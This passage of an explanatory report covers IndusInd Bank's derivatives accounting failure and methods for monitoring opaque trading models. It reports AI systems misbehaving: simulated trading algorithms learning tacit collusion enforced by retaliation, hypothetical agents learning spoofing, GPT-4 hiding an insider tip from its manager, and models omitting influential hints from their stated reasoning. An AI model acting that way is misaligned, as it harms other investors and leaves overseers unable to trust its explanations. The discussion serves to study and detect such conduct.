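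The trades were mainly currency derivatives used by the desk that managed the bank's balance sheet, according to BasisPoint Insight's *IndusInd Bank Finds ₹15.3 Billion Hole In Derivatives Trade*. Internal trades can be useful because they let one desk pass its risk to another that deals with outside banks, but the bank as a whole can't profit from them. If two desks end an internal swap early and desk B owes desk A ₹10 million, A's gain and B's loss cancel out. But if staff record A's gain as profit and B's loss as an asset, the bank's reported profit and assets both rise by ₹10 million, although no outsider has paid it anything.

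IndusInd apparently did something similar when it repaid foreign-currency borrowing early. BasisPoint Insight's *IndusInd Bank*, a commentary written before the investigations had finished, suggests that the bank added the cost of swaps to its assets and took the gains from ending them as profit. The forensic investigation later found that the main cause was incorrect accounting for internal trades, especially those ended early, which produced "notional profits", according to a further *Disclosure under Regulation 30* (2025) on 27 April. The total was ₹19.6 billion, or about $230 million.

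Reconciliation with other banks could not have found this, because no other bank was a party to the internal trades. Each entry could look reasonable on its own, as with the two subsidiaries' deposits, so IndusInd needed to add up both sides of every internal trade and investigate any total other than zero.

A program could do that sum every night if it had all the trades. The Wire reports that some internal swaps were manual and bypassed Calypso, the bank's treasury software. According to Outlook Business, PwC reviewed more than one million trades, 331,387 of them internal, and criticised weak controls over manual entries and adjustments made outside the system. PwC also warned of lapses in "maker-checker" review, in which one person enters a transaction and another approves it. An AI system that took its data from Calypso would have missed any swap that wasn't entered there.

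### Fifteen months of internal figures

Chief executive Sumant Kathpalia said the problem had existed since the derivatives desk opened five to seven years earlier, according to BasisPoint Insight's *IndusInd Brings In Third Audit Firm To Review Derivatives Accounting*. Central-bank rules issued in September 2023 exposed it. IndusInd stopped its internal trades when the rules took effect on 1 April 2024, but it didn't tell investors about the past profits for another 11 months.

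Kathpalia dated the discovery to September or October 2024. India's securities regulator, SEBI, found emails suggesting that managers knew a year earlier. Its interim order, which IndusInd Bank (2025) published, concerns alleged insider trading by Kathpalia and four other employees. SEBI issued the order before hearing from them, so its findings are provisional. The first four rows of the table come from that order.

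| Date of the figure | Estimated impact | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2023 | ₹17.5 billion | Accounting and treasury staff |
| 16 December 2023 | ₹15.7 billion | The chief executive and his deputy |
| 21 February 2024 | ₹20.9 billion, from the accounting firm KPMG | The bank |
| 5 May 2024 | ₹23.6 billion | Employees |
| 10 March 2025 | 2.35% of net worth, or about ₹15.3 billion | Investors |
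| 15 April 2025 | ₹19.8 billion, from PwC | Investors |
| 27 April 2025 | ₹19.6 billion, from Grant Thornton | Investors |

Some of the variation can be explained innocently, since the estimates cover different periods and KPMG said it was only checking the bank's own workings. Tax also matters, because IndusInd Bank described PwC's ₹19.8 billion as 2.27% of net worth after tax, and the percentage announced in March was probably after tax too. But uncertainty about the exact amount doesn't explain the silence. On 17 December 2023 Kathpalia had written to colleagues that the effect on the bank's capital was "very very serious".

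In IndusInd Bank's *Q4 FY25 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), chairman Sunil Mehta said directors did not know of the discrepancies when they approved the financial results for the periods concerned. He blamed lapses in internal controls and in reporting to the board. However, according to SEBI's order, the bank appointed KPMG through a board note dated 29 January 2024. Both statements could be true if the note presented KPMG's work as a routine check on new accounting rules, but the board's explanation would be much weaker if the note mentioned a possible loss of more than ₹15 billion.

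The bank also gave one person two jobs that it should have kept apart. Arun Khurana, the deputy chief executive, wrote in his resignation letter (IndusInd Bank, 2025) that he had oversight of the treasury. In January 2025 he also became chief financial officer, which made him responsible for the bank's accounts while he oversaw the department whose trades had distorted them. His appointment can't explain how the problem began years earlier, but it left the bank without a finance chief independent of the treasury when it disclosed the discrepancies.

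Internal audit was more effective once the problem was public. On 20 May 2025 it reported that the bank had wrongly recorded ₹1.7 billion of fee income in its small-loans business, according to IndusInd Bank (2025). The bank didn't explain in its public summaries why internal audit had missed the derivatives problem for so long. After reading the reports by internal audit and the outside firms, the board said it suspected fraud by employees with significant accounting and reporting roles.

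Kathpalia and Khurana resigned in April 2025. Outlook Business' *IndusInd Bank Fraud Probe* reports that a federal fraud office began an investigation that December, while the Mumbai police prepared to close theirs after finding no evidence that anyone siphoned off money. The board had kept Kathpalia formally employed during a disciplinary inquiry. Mint's *IndusInd Bank fires former MD Kathpalia post internal probe, invokes clawback arrangement* (2026) reports that it dismissed him in November 2026 and invoked its right to recover bonuses dating back to his appointment in March 2020.

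## Reading an opaque strategy from its positions and profits

IndusInd Bank could have found its false profits with a nightly calculation, without understanding any model. Similarly, a firm that can't follow a trading model's reasoning can still find out what positions the model holds, which market moves would cause losses and where the profits come from. The methods are older than AI and work equally well on a neural network, a fixed rule or a human trader.

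| Method | Data the firm needs |
|---|---|
| Position record | Every trade reported by brokers and exchanges, and daily holdings and cash from custodians |
| Exposure regression | Daily returns based on independent prices, and the returns of market factors on the same days |
| Profit attribution | Yesterday's positions, today's trades and fees, and prices for both days |
| Backtest | Each day's loss forecast and the result that followed |
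| Stress test | Current holdings, and a way to revalue them at other prices |

### What the strategy holds

A broker reports each completed trade with its price, quantity and time. The firm should receive these reports directly, in a database that the trading system can't edit. The firm then calculates its current position by taking yesterday's confirmed position, adding purchases, subtracting sales and adjusting for events such as share splits.

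Suppose a system starts the day with 40,000 shares of one company, and the broker reports purchases of 25,000 and sales of 10,000. The position is now 55,000, but the system's own record shows 50,000 and the custodian's shows 40,000. The custodian's figure is probably right, because shares usually change hands a day or more after the trade. It should reach 55,000 later in the week. The system's record is 5,000 shares short, which is urgent because the system will base its next order on the wrong number.

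For derivatives, the firm also needs the terms of each contract, and it has to include trades that staff entered by hand.

The firm can use this record to estimate how long the strategy keeps its holdings. A strategy that owns $100 million of shares and sells $10 million of them a day keeps each holding for about ten days on average. If daily sales rise to $50 million, the average falls to two days. The strategy is then behaving quite differently from the one the firm approved, even if its description and profits haven't changed.

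### How much of the return comes from the market

The next step is to estimate exposures with a regression, a statistical method that finds the straight-line relationship that best fits the data:

r = a + b1 f1 + b2 f2 + ... + e

Here r is the strategy's return on a given day. The factors f1, f2 and so on are that day's returns on things that might drive it, such as the stock market or the euro. Each b is the strategy's exposure to one factor, so if f1 is the stock market's return and b1 is 0.5, a 1% rise in the market adds about 0.5% to the strategy's return. The constant a is the average daily return that the factors don't explain, and e is whatever is left over that day. The regression sets a and the b's to minimise the sum of the squares of the daily leftovers.

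A hypothetical strategy with $100 million of capital is described as market-neutral, meaning that it should make or lose money on its choice of shares and not on the market as a whole. It owns $100 million of shares and has sold short $100 million of others. Its market exposure was about zero when the firm approved it.

Over the last 60 trading days, the standard deviation of daily returns was 1% for the market and 0.6% for the strategy, and the correlation between the two was 0.58. With a single factor, b is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations, so b = 0.58 × 0.6 ÷ 1, or about 0.35. The margin of error is roughly ±0.13, which gives a range that excludes zero. A 10% fall in the market would cost the firm about $3.5 million. If the market rose 6% during those 60 days, that added about $2.1 million to profits, which managers could easily have mistaken for the result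 of good stock picking.

The strategy still owns as much as it has sold short, so a limit on its net position would not reveal the change. But the model now owns shares that rise and fall more than the market, with an average exposure of 1.20, and has sold short steadier ones, with an average of 0.85. On $100 million, that difference is $35 million of market exposure. If the firm has an exposure figure for each share, it can calculate this from the position record on the day it happens, whereas the regression needs weeks of returns. Doing both is worthwhile because a disagreement between them may point to a missing position.

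The regression is much worse at measuring skill. Suppose the estimate of a is 0.02% per day, or about 5% per year. After 60 days, its standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is about 0.06%, three times the estimate. The firm would need more than nine years of similar returns to be reasonably sure that a was above zero.

### When the regression misleads

Options can hide a large exposure because their value doesn't move in a straight line with the market. Suppose a strategy sells options that pay the buyer if the market moves sharply in either direction. It earns $50,000 on a quiet day and loses $1 million whenever the market rises or falls by 3%. Because the loss is the same in either direction, the best straight line is flat and b is zero. If all 60 days were quiet, the regression would also show a steady return of 12.5% a year on a $100 million strategy. Adding the size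 of the market's move as another factor helps, but only if the sample contains some large moves.

Fast trading causes a similar problem. A strategy that owns $50 million of shares every morning and is short $50 million every afternoon has a b of about zero in daily data, but it loses money in both halves of a day when the market falls in the morning and recovers in the afternoon. The firm needs positions and returns for shorter intervals, perhaps every five minutes, to detect this exposure.

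A short sample makes the estimates noisy, but a long one can hide a recent change. If the market-neutral strategy had no market exposure for 200 days and an exposure of 0.35 for the next 50, a regression on all 250 days would give an exposure of about 0.07. Using only the last 20 days would catch the change sooner, but with a margin of error of about 0.22. Testing many factors on few days is also risky, since about one in 20 irrelevant factors will pass the usual statistical test by chance.

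All these estimates depend on positions being priced honestly. If traders value their own positions, as they did at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, the returns may look smoother and the exposures smaller than they are.

### Explaining one day's profit

Profit attribution uses the exposures to explain a single day's profit. Suppose the strategy also has a $20 million exposure to the euro. On one day, the market rises by 2%, the euro rises by 1% and the strategy makes $1.2 million.

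| Source of profit | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Known exposures | $35 million × 2%, plus $20 million × 1% | $0.90 million |
| New trades | 200,000 shares bought at $50.00 that closed at $50.50 | $0.10 million |
| Fees | Commissions and the cost of borrowing shares | −$0.05 million |
| Unexplained | The remainder | $0.25 million |
| Total | | $1.20 million |

About 21% of the profit is unexplained. Banks usually assign the investigation to product control, the part of the finance department that checks trading profits. A smaller firm can give the job to anyone competent who neither runs the strategy nor earns a bonus from it.

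The investigator first checks the prices and looks for missing trades, then revalues each holding separately. This may show that $230,000 of the $250,000 came from shares that did better than the market, which is how a market-neutral strategy is supposed to earn its money. Only $20,000 would then be left to explain. But if the individual shares account for just $30,000, the other $220,000 came from something else, such as a holding valued at the wrong price or a position missing from the record. The people who run the strategy can suggest an explanation, but the investigator should decide whether to accept it.

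An unexplained gain, like Zillow's unexpected profit in 2021, deserves as much attention as a loss. If a position missing from the record earned $220,000 when the market rose by 2%, it could lose about as much when the market falls by 2%. If the gain came from valuing a position incorrectly, the firm didn't actually make that money.

A firm that investigates only when the unexplained part exceeds 10% of profit will end up investigating trivial amounts on days when total profit is close to zero, so it also needs a dollar threshold. It should also avoid relying on monthly totals, because ten unexplained gains of $250,000 and ten unexplained losses of the same size add up to zero, even though the firm failed to explain $5 million of movements. If the unexplained gains tend to come on days when oil prices rise, the strategy probably has an exposure to oil that the firm has not listed.

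International capital rules require a version of this comparison for trading desks at banks that use their own market-risk models. Britain has postponed that part of the rules until January 2028, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Markets View* (2026), and firms can keep their current models until then.

### Forecast losses and stress tests

Value at risk (VaR) is a forecast for the previous day's positions, so the fairest backtest compares it with what those positions would have earned if nobody had traded. Losses should exceed a sound 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days in 250, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 6 to 19 such breaches.

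Too few breaches can also be a warning. If the days are independent, the chance of no breaches in 250 is about 1 in 370,000. A firm with such a record should suspect that its VaR is far too high or that somebody is smoothing the marks. Even if the yearly total is fine, twelve breaches within three weeks suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile.

A backtest covers the positions the strategy used to have, which may differ greatly from those it has now. A stress test revalues current holdings under a severe scenario, such as a repeat of an earlier crash. Suppose a strategy has sold options on $40 million of a share index that compensate the buyer for the part of any fall beyond 5%. On an ordinary day, these options might behave like only $8 million of shares, so a simple estimate of the loss in a 20% crash is $1.6 million. Revaluing the options shows that the strategy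 would pay for 15 percentage points of the fall, or $6 million.

The firm can also look for the smallest market move that would cost it $10 million. Either way, a stress test normally assumes that the holdings stay the same, but a live system will keep trading during a crash and may make its losses smaller or much larger.

### The FMSB's case for watching outputs

None of these methods requires an explanation of the model, so they fit the FMSB's advice to concentrate on monitoring outputs. A firm can measure afterwards how accurate a price forecast was, even if nobody can tell which inputs produced it. The FMSB also argues that the risk comes more from the scope and complexity of a task than from the AI technique, so the same limits set outside the AI can work for any model.

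In its hardest example, which is hypothetical, two large dealers independently use AI agents as market makers in the bonds of medium-sized companies. The agents learn from their own results and adjust their quotes and order sizes with little human input.

The FMSB describes several ways this could go wrong. Similar agents might all withdraw their quotes in response to the same news, which would make prices jump. An agent might also treat the effect of its own trades as a market trend and trade even faster. Without anyone intending it, an agent could learn to place large orders and quickly cancel them because this helps its other orders to trade, which is a form of market manipulation called spoofing.

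A limit on order size would not reliably prevent spoofing, since each order could be within the limit. The FMSB therefore wants independent controls that also search for prohibited patterns of behaviour. It acknowledges that under current rules, agents with this much autonomy would make it hard to decide how to test a system and whether its controls are adequate. It is less worried about collusion, which it considers no different in principle from collusion between human traders.

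### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

Collusion is hard to detect by monitoring outputs because the harm comes from how two systems behave together, while each firm checks only its own system. For example, two traders might both know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, in a market where every unit either of them buys raises the price they both pay by $1.

| Units each trader buys | Price rise | Profit |
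|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $8 | $16 each |
| 3 and 3 | $6 | $18 each |
| 4 and 3 | $7 | $20 for the first, $15 for the second |

If the traders compete, each buys 4 units. Both would earn more by buying 3, but then either could gain another $2 by going back to 4. They will keep buying 3 only if something discourages this. For example, if both traders respond to a large price rise by buying 4 units in each of the next two rounds, the trader who went back to 4 first gains $2 and then loses $4.

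Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether algorithms could learn such behaviour in a simulated market. In the basic version, two algorithms traded a new asset in every round, both knowing its true value, and a market maker set the price. The other participants were noise traders, who bought and sold at random, and investors who responded to the price but had no information about the asset's value.

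The algorithms used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each kept a table of 46,500 entries, with an estimated value for every order size in every situation it could recognise. A situation consisted of the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. After each round, the algorithm updated one entry, giving 99% weight to the old estimate and 1% to a new one based on the profit it had just made and the prospects for later rounds. It chose orders at random at first, then gradually switched to those with the highest estimates. It could not communicate with the other algorithm, and its only goal was its own profit.

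In a market with little random trading, the algorithms learned to trade less aggressively. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level, on average about three-quarters of the way to a perfect cartel's profits. The researchers then disturbed the price. The algorithms ignored a very small disturbance, but after larger ones both traded aggressively in the next round and less so in the round after. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profit disappeared, which is good evidence that the threat of punishment had sustained it.

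In a market with a lot of random trading, the algorithms also earned extra profits, but for a different reason. If an algorithm traded aggressively and was unlucky, it gave that strategy a very low value and rarely tried it again. If it was lucky, it kept using the strategy and eventually corrected its overestimate. Both algorithms therefore became too cautious, which happened to benefit them. When the researchers forced one to trade more aggressively, the other did not respond.

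Every method described so far could miss either kind of behaviour. In the example with two traders, an order for 3 units is less likely to breach a limit than an order for 4. The positions reconcile, the smaller holding probably reduces VaR, and the profit comes from buying below the true value, as the firm intended. Managers would see a successful strategy, and might learn otherwise only when a competitor changed its software and started buying 4 units, which would cut the firm's profit from $18 to $15.

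### How strong the objection is

The FMSB suggests that coordination between AI systems would probably depend on goals that encouraged it. In the simulation, the ordinary goal of maximising one's own profit was enough to produce it. Goals do still matter, though. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) reports a simulation in which an agent that could gain only at its rival's expense competed hard for orders and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. This result is not very reassuring, because few firms would train a trading system to harm a competitor.

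The comparison with human traders is also weaker than it looks, because people who fix prices usually have to talk to each other, and compliance staff can search their messages. Goldstein (2026) told the European Central Bank's annual forum that detecting human collusion relies on explicit communication or shared intent. The algorithms in the study left no evidence of either.

For the same reason, Brown argued in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025) that behaviour without agreement or intent isn't collusion. He has a good point about the noisy market, where the algorithms made the same mistake independently, and Dou and colleagues accept that some earlier research would not call this collusion. His argument is weaker for the quiet market, where each algorithm's restraint depended on how the other would react. In both markets, whatever the behaviour is called, other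 investors paid for the extra profits and prices contained less information.

The simulation differs greatly from a real market. The algorithms were simple and needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to reach stable strategies, in a market whose rules never changed. More competitors generally meant less collusion. Dou and colleagues also gave all the algorithms the same design and settings, although Goldstein says in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* that this helps collusion but isn't necessary for it.

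Later work weakens the objection that learning takes too long. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found that more advanced algorithms that set the prices of goods could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. In only 36% of his simulations were the learned punishments strong enough to make a one-round price cut unprofitable.

The simulation in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) is the closest match to real trading software. Two separately trained agents each had to sell 100 units over ten periods, and every sale lowered the price for both. Each agent saw the price history and its own trades but not the other's. After 40,000 practice sales, all ten pairs had lower costs than the competitive benchmark. The researchers then forced one agent to open with a trade from a schedule that would have been profitable against an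 opponent that didn't react. The other agent sold faster in the following periods, and in every pair this cost the first agent more than it had gained. But the simulation had almost no random price movement, and in the study by Dou and colleagues, heavy random trading prevented punishment from working.

Nobody has yet shown that trading algorithms have learned to collude in a real financial market. Goldstein says limited data make this hard to study. The simulations therefore show that the FMSB's controls could miss collusion, but not that firms are already missing it.

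A firm can look for the problem in a simulator before it deploys an agent. It can let two copies of the agent trade against each other, force one to trade more aggressively for a single round, and check whether the other retaliates. This test would not detect the excessive caution that the algorithms learned in the noisy market, because those algorithms did not retaliate. To detect that caution, the firm can train a new agent against a fixed copy of the old one's trades. If the new agent earns more by trading more aggressively, the old one was too cautious.

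Passing both tests doesn't show how the agent will behave with a competitor's system, which the firm can't copy. Once the agent is live, the firm can at least compare the agent's prices with its costs. Suppose a bond-trading agent used to buy at 99.75 and sell at 100.25, and six months later it buys at 99.50 and sells at 100.50. If volatility and the cost of holding bonds haven't changed, the firm should find out why customers now pay twice as much to trade. The agent may have learned to avoid informed customers, or it may have learned that its competitor won't undercut it. Usually only the trading venue or a regulator can tell which, because that requires seeing both firms' orders.

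## Explanations, replay and alarms for models that keep changing

Monitoring a bond agent's prices can show that customers now pay twice as much to trade, but not what the agent has learned. To find that out, the firm has to examine how the model turns inputs into decisions, and repeat the work after each retraining, because an explanation of last month's model may be wrong for this month's.

### Dividing an order among the inputs

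Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It starts with every input at a typical value, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's Shapley value is the average change in output from switching that input, taken over every possible order of switching.

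An invented model decides how many shares to buy from two inputs, the recent price trend and a score for the day's news.

| Inputs at their actual values | Shares the model would buy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Price trend only | 2,000 |
| News only | 1,000 |
| Both | 9,000 |

If the trend comes first, it adds 2,000 shares and the news then adds 7,000. If the news comes first, it adds 1,000 and the trend then adds 8,000. On average, the trend contributes 5,000 shares and the news 4,000, which add up to the actual order of 9,000. Ten inputs would have more than 3.6 million possible sequences, so firms usually rely on software known as SHAP. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes versions of it for tree-based models and neural networks.

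A manager could easily misread the 4,000. Without the news, the model would have bought 2,000 shares, not 5,000, because most of the order came from the combination of good news and a rising price. The result also depends on what counts as typical. If the firm compares today with a period when the news was equally good, the explanation credits no shares to the news and 8,000 to the trend.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) applies the method to a neural network that chooses how much of each share to hold. The researchers used it to compare the network's bets with their results, and traced one month's loss to a bet against the market as a whole. A risk manager can use such a finding to ask specific questions.

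But an input that strongly influences the holdings may contribute little to the profit. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) traces each input's contribution to the portfolio's holdings, trading volume, and returns before and after costs. It finds that the contributions to holdings and to results are related but distinct. The researchers also tried using attributions to adjust how much the portfolio relied on each input. This depended critically on how stable the attributions were, so the researchers averaged them over time and across models. A firm should be wary of an attribution from a single day for the same reason.

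### Replaying a decision with one input changed

To replay a decision, the firm runs the same version of the model on the stored inputs but changes one of them. If the model ordered 9,000 shares and a replay without the news gives an order for 2,000, the news made a difference of 7,000 shares. Managers usually want to know what difference an input made, and a replay can show this without access to the numbers inside the model. The firm must have kept the inputs, the settings and the exact model version. For an AI agent, it also needs a copy of everything the agent read, since web pages may change.

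Changing one input at a time can mislead when either of two inputs would have been enough to produce the decision. If a model buys 9,000 shares whenever the trend or the news is good, and both are good, removing either one leaves the order unchanged. Two separate replays would suggest that neither mattered. The firm therefore has to remove some inputs together, but with many inputs it can't try every combination.

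A language model may also give different answers to identical inputs. If an agent sells in 60 of 100 replays with a news story and in 50 of 100 without it, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the story may have had no effect. About 400 replays of each kind would be enough to detect a real 10-point difference with reasonable confidence, though the cost might limit such tests to important trades.

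*LiveTradeBench* (2025) applies a related test to trading agents built on language models. It kept the agents' decisions but delayed them by a number of days, then recalculated the returns. The delays consistently reduced performance, which suggests that the agents were responding to current market information and not trading at random, but the test doesn't show which information they used. The study also used another language model to record whether each day's reasoning mentioned the portfolio, past prices or the news. However, an agent can mention the news even if it didn't affect the trade. Replaying the decision without the news would directly test whether it did.

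A replay shows only what the model would have ordered. It can't show how prices or competitors would have responded, so the firm should be cautious about estimating profit from replayed orders.

### A simple model that imitates a complex one

The firm can also fit a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the complex model's inputs and decisions. The tree might show that the system usually buys when the trend is positive and volatility is low, which gives an overseer a rule to read. The firm can check how closely the tree matches the system by testing it on decisions that weren't used to build it.

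A decision tree can match the system on most decisions and still be wrong in the cases that matter most. For example, it might match 970 of 1,000 daily decisions but be wrong on all 25 days when the market fell sharply. It would be 97% accurate but useless for predicting what the system does in a crash. Two trees with different rules can also match the system equally well, so a close match doesn't prove that the system follows the tree's rules.

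A decision tree trained to imitate the approved model can help detect drift. If the tree normally matches 97% of the model's decisions but matches only 17 of 21 daily decisions this month, chance alone would produce four or more mismatches in about one month in 300, assuming that mismatches are independent. The market may have changed instead of the model. The firm can check this by running the approved version on the same 21 days.

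### A language model's written reasons

A language model can also write its own explanation. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. A log can show whether an agent opened a document, but not whether the document influenced its decision.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which models used hidden cues to reach their answers but left them out of their written reasoning. In later experiments, more advanced reasoning models also rarely disclosed hints that had clearly influenced their answers. The omitted factor may be the one a firm most needs to know about, as with the insider tip that GPT-4 hid from its manager.

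The most favourable evidence comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The researchers showed a second model the first one's answer to a question, then asked it to predict how the first would answer an altered version. The altered question might, for example, change only a patient's age. The predictions were better when the second model could also read the first one's explanation. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain information about how the model decides, although the researchers saw significant room for improvement.

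Both results can be true, since an explanation may mention a patient's age and leave out a hint that the model was not supposed to use. *TriEx* (2026) found that language-model agents playing games that involved betting gave less faithful reasons as the games became more complex and provided more information. It checked the agents' stated reasons against their actions and against figures such as the odds. Trading is probably closer to those complex games than to a short question about two patients.

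Asking a model to explain its decision can change the decision. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), asking for a one-sentence explanation made most conversational models' risky choices more rational by an economist's standard. Asking for a full mathematical explanation often made them less rational than the short one did. Both requests made Claude 4.5 Haiku less rational. A firm that asks its agent for explanations only during audits may therefore be testing behaviour that differs from the agent's behaviour in live use.

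Researchers disagree even about how to test whether an explanation is faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit explanations that a model writes about itself, partly because a single run reveals little about a system whose answers vary. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts that a written rationale can suggest a possible reason for a decision, but not that a plausible rationale shows what caused it. That is a sensible rule for a trading firm. If an agent says it sold because of a profit warning, the firm can replay the decision many times without the warning. If the agent still sells just as often, the stated reason is at best incomplete.

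A model can accurately explain a bad decision. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested four small language models on tasks such as predicting bankruptcy and loan repayment. Their average scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. A firm would have little reason to follow such predictions, even if the model explained them accurately.

### Whether a firm must be able to explain the model

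According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), trading algorithms should be explainable, but the FMSB expects practical limits on how far complex models can be explained.

*Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, supports part of each position. It calls explainability essential for accountability and regulatory compliance, but says the techniques available for complex models have notable limitations.

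To satisfy ESMA, a firm needs an account, which its compliance staff can follow in general terms, of what the AI contributes to an order. It must also timestamp, approve and record every material change. To follow the FMSB's approach, the firm needs reproducible outputs, a record of forecast accuracy, limits that the model can't alter, and named people who answer for the model's actions. A firm could do all of this and still be unable to explain to a regulator why its model made a particular trade.

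One of the FMSB's hypothetical cases shows a limit of monitoring outputs. A dealer uses AI to search its notes, emails, calls and past trades with a client before quoting a price. The system finds that the client has traded much less over the past two months and recommends a worse price. The FMSB acknowledges that if the client objects, the dealer may not be able to say why the price changed. Monitoring could show that similar clients in different regions pay different prices, but it would not explain the client's own price.

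ESMA's position has the opposite weakness. A firm that produces an explanation because a regulator expects one may choose whichever attribution chart or written rationale sounds most convincing. Replaying the order with the AI's signal set to neutral is a more useful compromise. If the replay shows that the algorithm would have sold 20,000 shares instead of 50,000, that explains how the AI affected the order, and someone else can check it. The firm still wouldn't know why the network produced that signal, and ESMA might want more.

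### A monitor based on covariance

Replay can also help a firm notice that a model has changed. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose a monitor that measures how strongly a model's decisions depend on a cost, and raises an alarm when that dependence changes. They assume the model chooses a decision x to minimise

c × x + h(x)

where c is a cost per unit that varies, and h(x) is everything else the model takes into account, such as a penalty for risk. Regret is the average loss from acting on the expected cost instead of the actual one. A model that barely reacts to the cost has a low regret, because it would lose little by ignoring it.

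In a simple case, the total cost is cx + x²/2, where positive x means buying, negative x means selling, and x²/2 penalises large trades. The total is lowest when x = −c. If c is equally likely to be 2 or −2, its mean is 0 and its variance is 4. A model that used the mean of c instead of its actual value would choose x = 0.

| Actual c | Best x | Total cost at the best x | Total cost at x = 0 | Loss from ignoring c |
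|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −4 + 2 = −2 | 0 | 2 |
| −2 | 2 | −4 + 2 = −2 | 0 | 2 |

Regret is therefore 2. The covariance of c and x, which measures how they move together, is the average of c × x, or −4. Its size is twice the regret because it leaves out the penalty x²/2, which averages 2.

Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, proves a general version of this relationship. It gradually moves the cost from its mean m to its actual value, using c_u = m + u(c − m), where u rises from 0 to 1:

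Regret = −∫ Cov(c_u, x(c_u)) / u du, from u = 0 to u = 1

In the example, c_u is uc and the best decision is −uc, so their covariance is −4u². Dividing by u and changing the sign gives 4u, and the area under that line from 0 to 1 is 2.

Regret is exactly half the size of the covariance whenever the best decision changes in proportion to the cost, but not for a yes-or-no decision. If the model can only buy one unit or nothing, has no penalty for size, and faces the same two costs, it buys when c is −2 and gains 2 half the time. Regret and the size of the covariance are then both 1. In every case covered by the proof, regret is at most the size of the covariance.

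A firm implementing the monitor should check which formula it uses. An earlier paper, *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026), equates regret with the full covariance for quadratic problems like this one, which would give 4 in the example. The factor of two matters if the firm reports regret as an amount of money, but it does not affect an alarm that compares a model with its own past, provided the firm uses the same formula throughout.

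### What replay adds

A firm can calculate the covariance from past costs and decisions alone, even for a supplier's model that it can't inspect. But the model's other inputs also affect its decisions, which makes the covariance noisy.

With replay access, the firm can rerun the model on each past decision, changing the cost in small steps while holding the other inputs fixed. This isolates the effect of the cost and lets the firm calculate regret without assuming that the response is proportional. A window of 20 decisions with 16 intermediate costs takes 341 runs, which is trivial for a small neural network but could be expensive for an agent built on a large language model. Aldridge and Krawciw want contracts with suppliers to guarantee this access. In its outsourcing guidance, ESMA asks for access to data, test documents and records, which might not include permission to run the model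 on altered inputs.

Aldridge and Krawciw tested both versions on 500 periods of artificial data. The simulated model chose trade sizes of up to 1.5 units in either direction, based on a random cost and other random inputs. In period 300, they made the model six times as sensitive to the cost. Each monitor looked at the last 20 periods and raised an alarm if its estimate of regret was more than four standard deviations above its earlier average.

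| | With replay | With past costs and decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate before the change | 0.107 | 0.128 |
| Alarm level | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Average estimate after the change | 0.502 | 0.413 |
| First alarm after the change | 7 periods | 55 periods |
| False alarms in the 100 periods before the change | None | None |

The monitor without replay was slow because its average estimate stayed below its alarm level even after the change, so only a random fluctuation could set off the alarm. If each period were a trading day, detection would have taken 11 weeks. In repeated simulations with different settings, the replay monitor detected every change, after 4 to 11 periods on average, and the monitor without replay took roughly three times as long.

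All this evidence is synthetic. The researchers wrote the model, chose the kind of change and made it large. A smaller change could have taken far longer to detect. If the model had become only 50% more sensitive, its true regret would have risen from 0.10 to about 0.15, well below the replay monitor's alarm level.

A much simpler check, counting how often the model hit its position limit, would also have worked in this simulation. The model hit the limit about once in 190 periods before the change and about once in four afterwards. A firm that investigated whenever the model hit the limit three times within 20 periods would have noticed the change after about 12 periods on average, without replay. The more elaborate monitor is most useful when a change leaves trades well inside their limits.

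### What the alarm can miss

The alarm detects a change in how the model responds to one chosen cost. It doesn't explain the change or show that it is harmful, since reacting more strongly to costs may be an improvement. It can also miss a model that has started to rely on false news stories but responds to costs as before. Any fault already present when the firm set the alarm level becomes part of the monitor's baseline.

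A model can also become less responsive, like the algorithms in the study by Dou and colleagues that learned to trade cautiously. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore suggest a second alarm for unusually low regret, but it would hardly work with the settings of their test. The upper alarm level is about 0.14 above the earlier average, so the lower one would be the same distance below it, at about −0.04. Regret can't be negative, so even a model that stopped reacting to costs altogether would not trigger the alarm. Using 80 periods instead of 20 would raise the lower level to about 0.035, but the alarm would respond more slowly.

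The alarm also needs a record of normal behaviour. In the test, the researchers set the alarm level using 180 periods of an unchanged model's behaviour, which would be more than eight months of daily decisions. A firm that retrains its model every month never has that much data on one version, but it can create the record by replaying older inputs through the approved version.

The formula assumes that the model minimises a cost of the specified form, so it may not apply to an agent built on a language model, which may follow no consistent objective. Replay partly checks this assumption, because if it holds, the response can't weaken as the cost moves further from its mean. Aldridge and Krawciw treat a weakening response as an alarm in itself. But if an agent violates the assumption from the start, the firm needs a different monitor.

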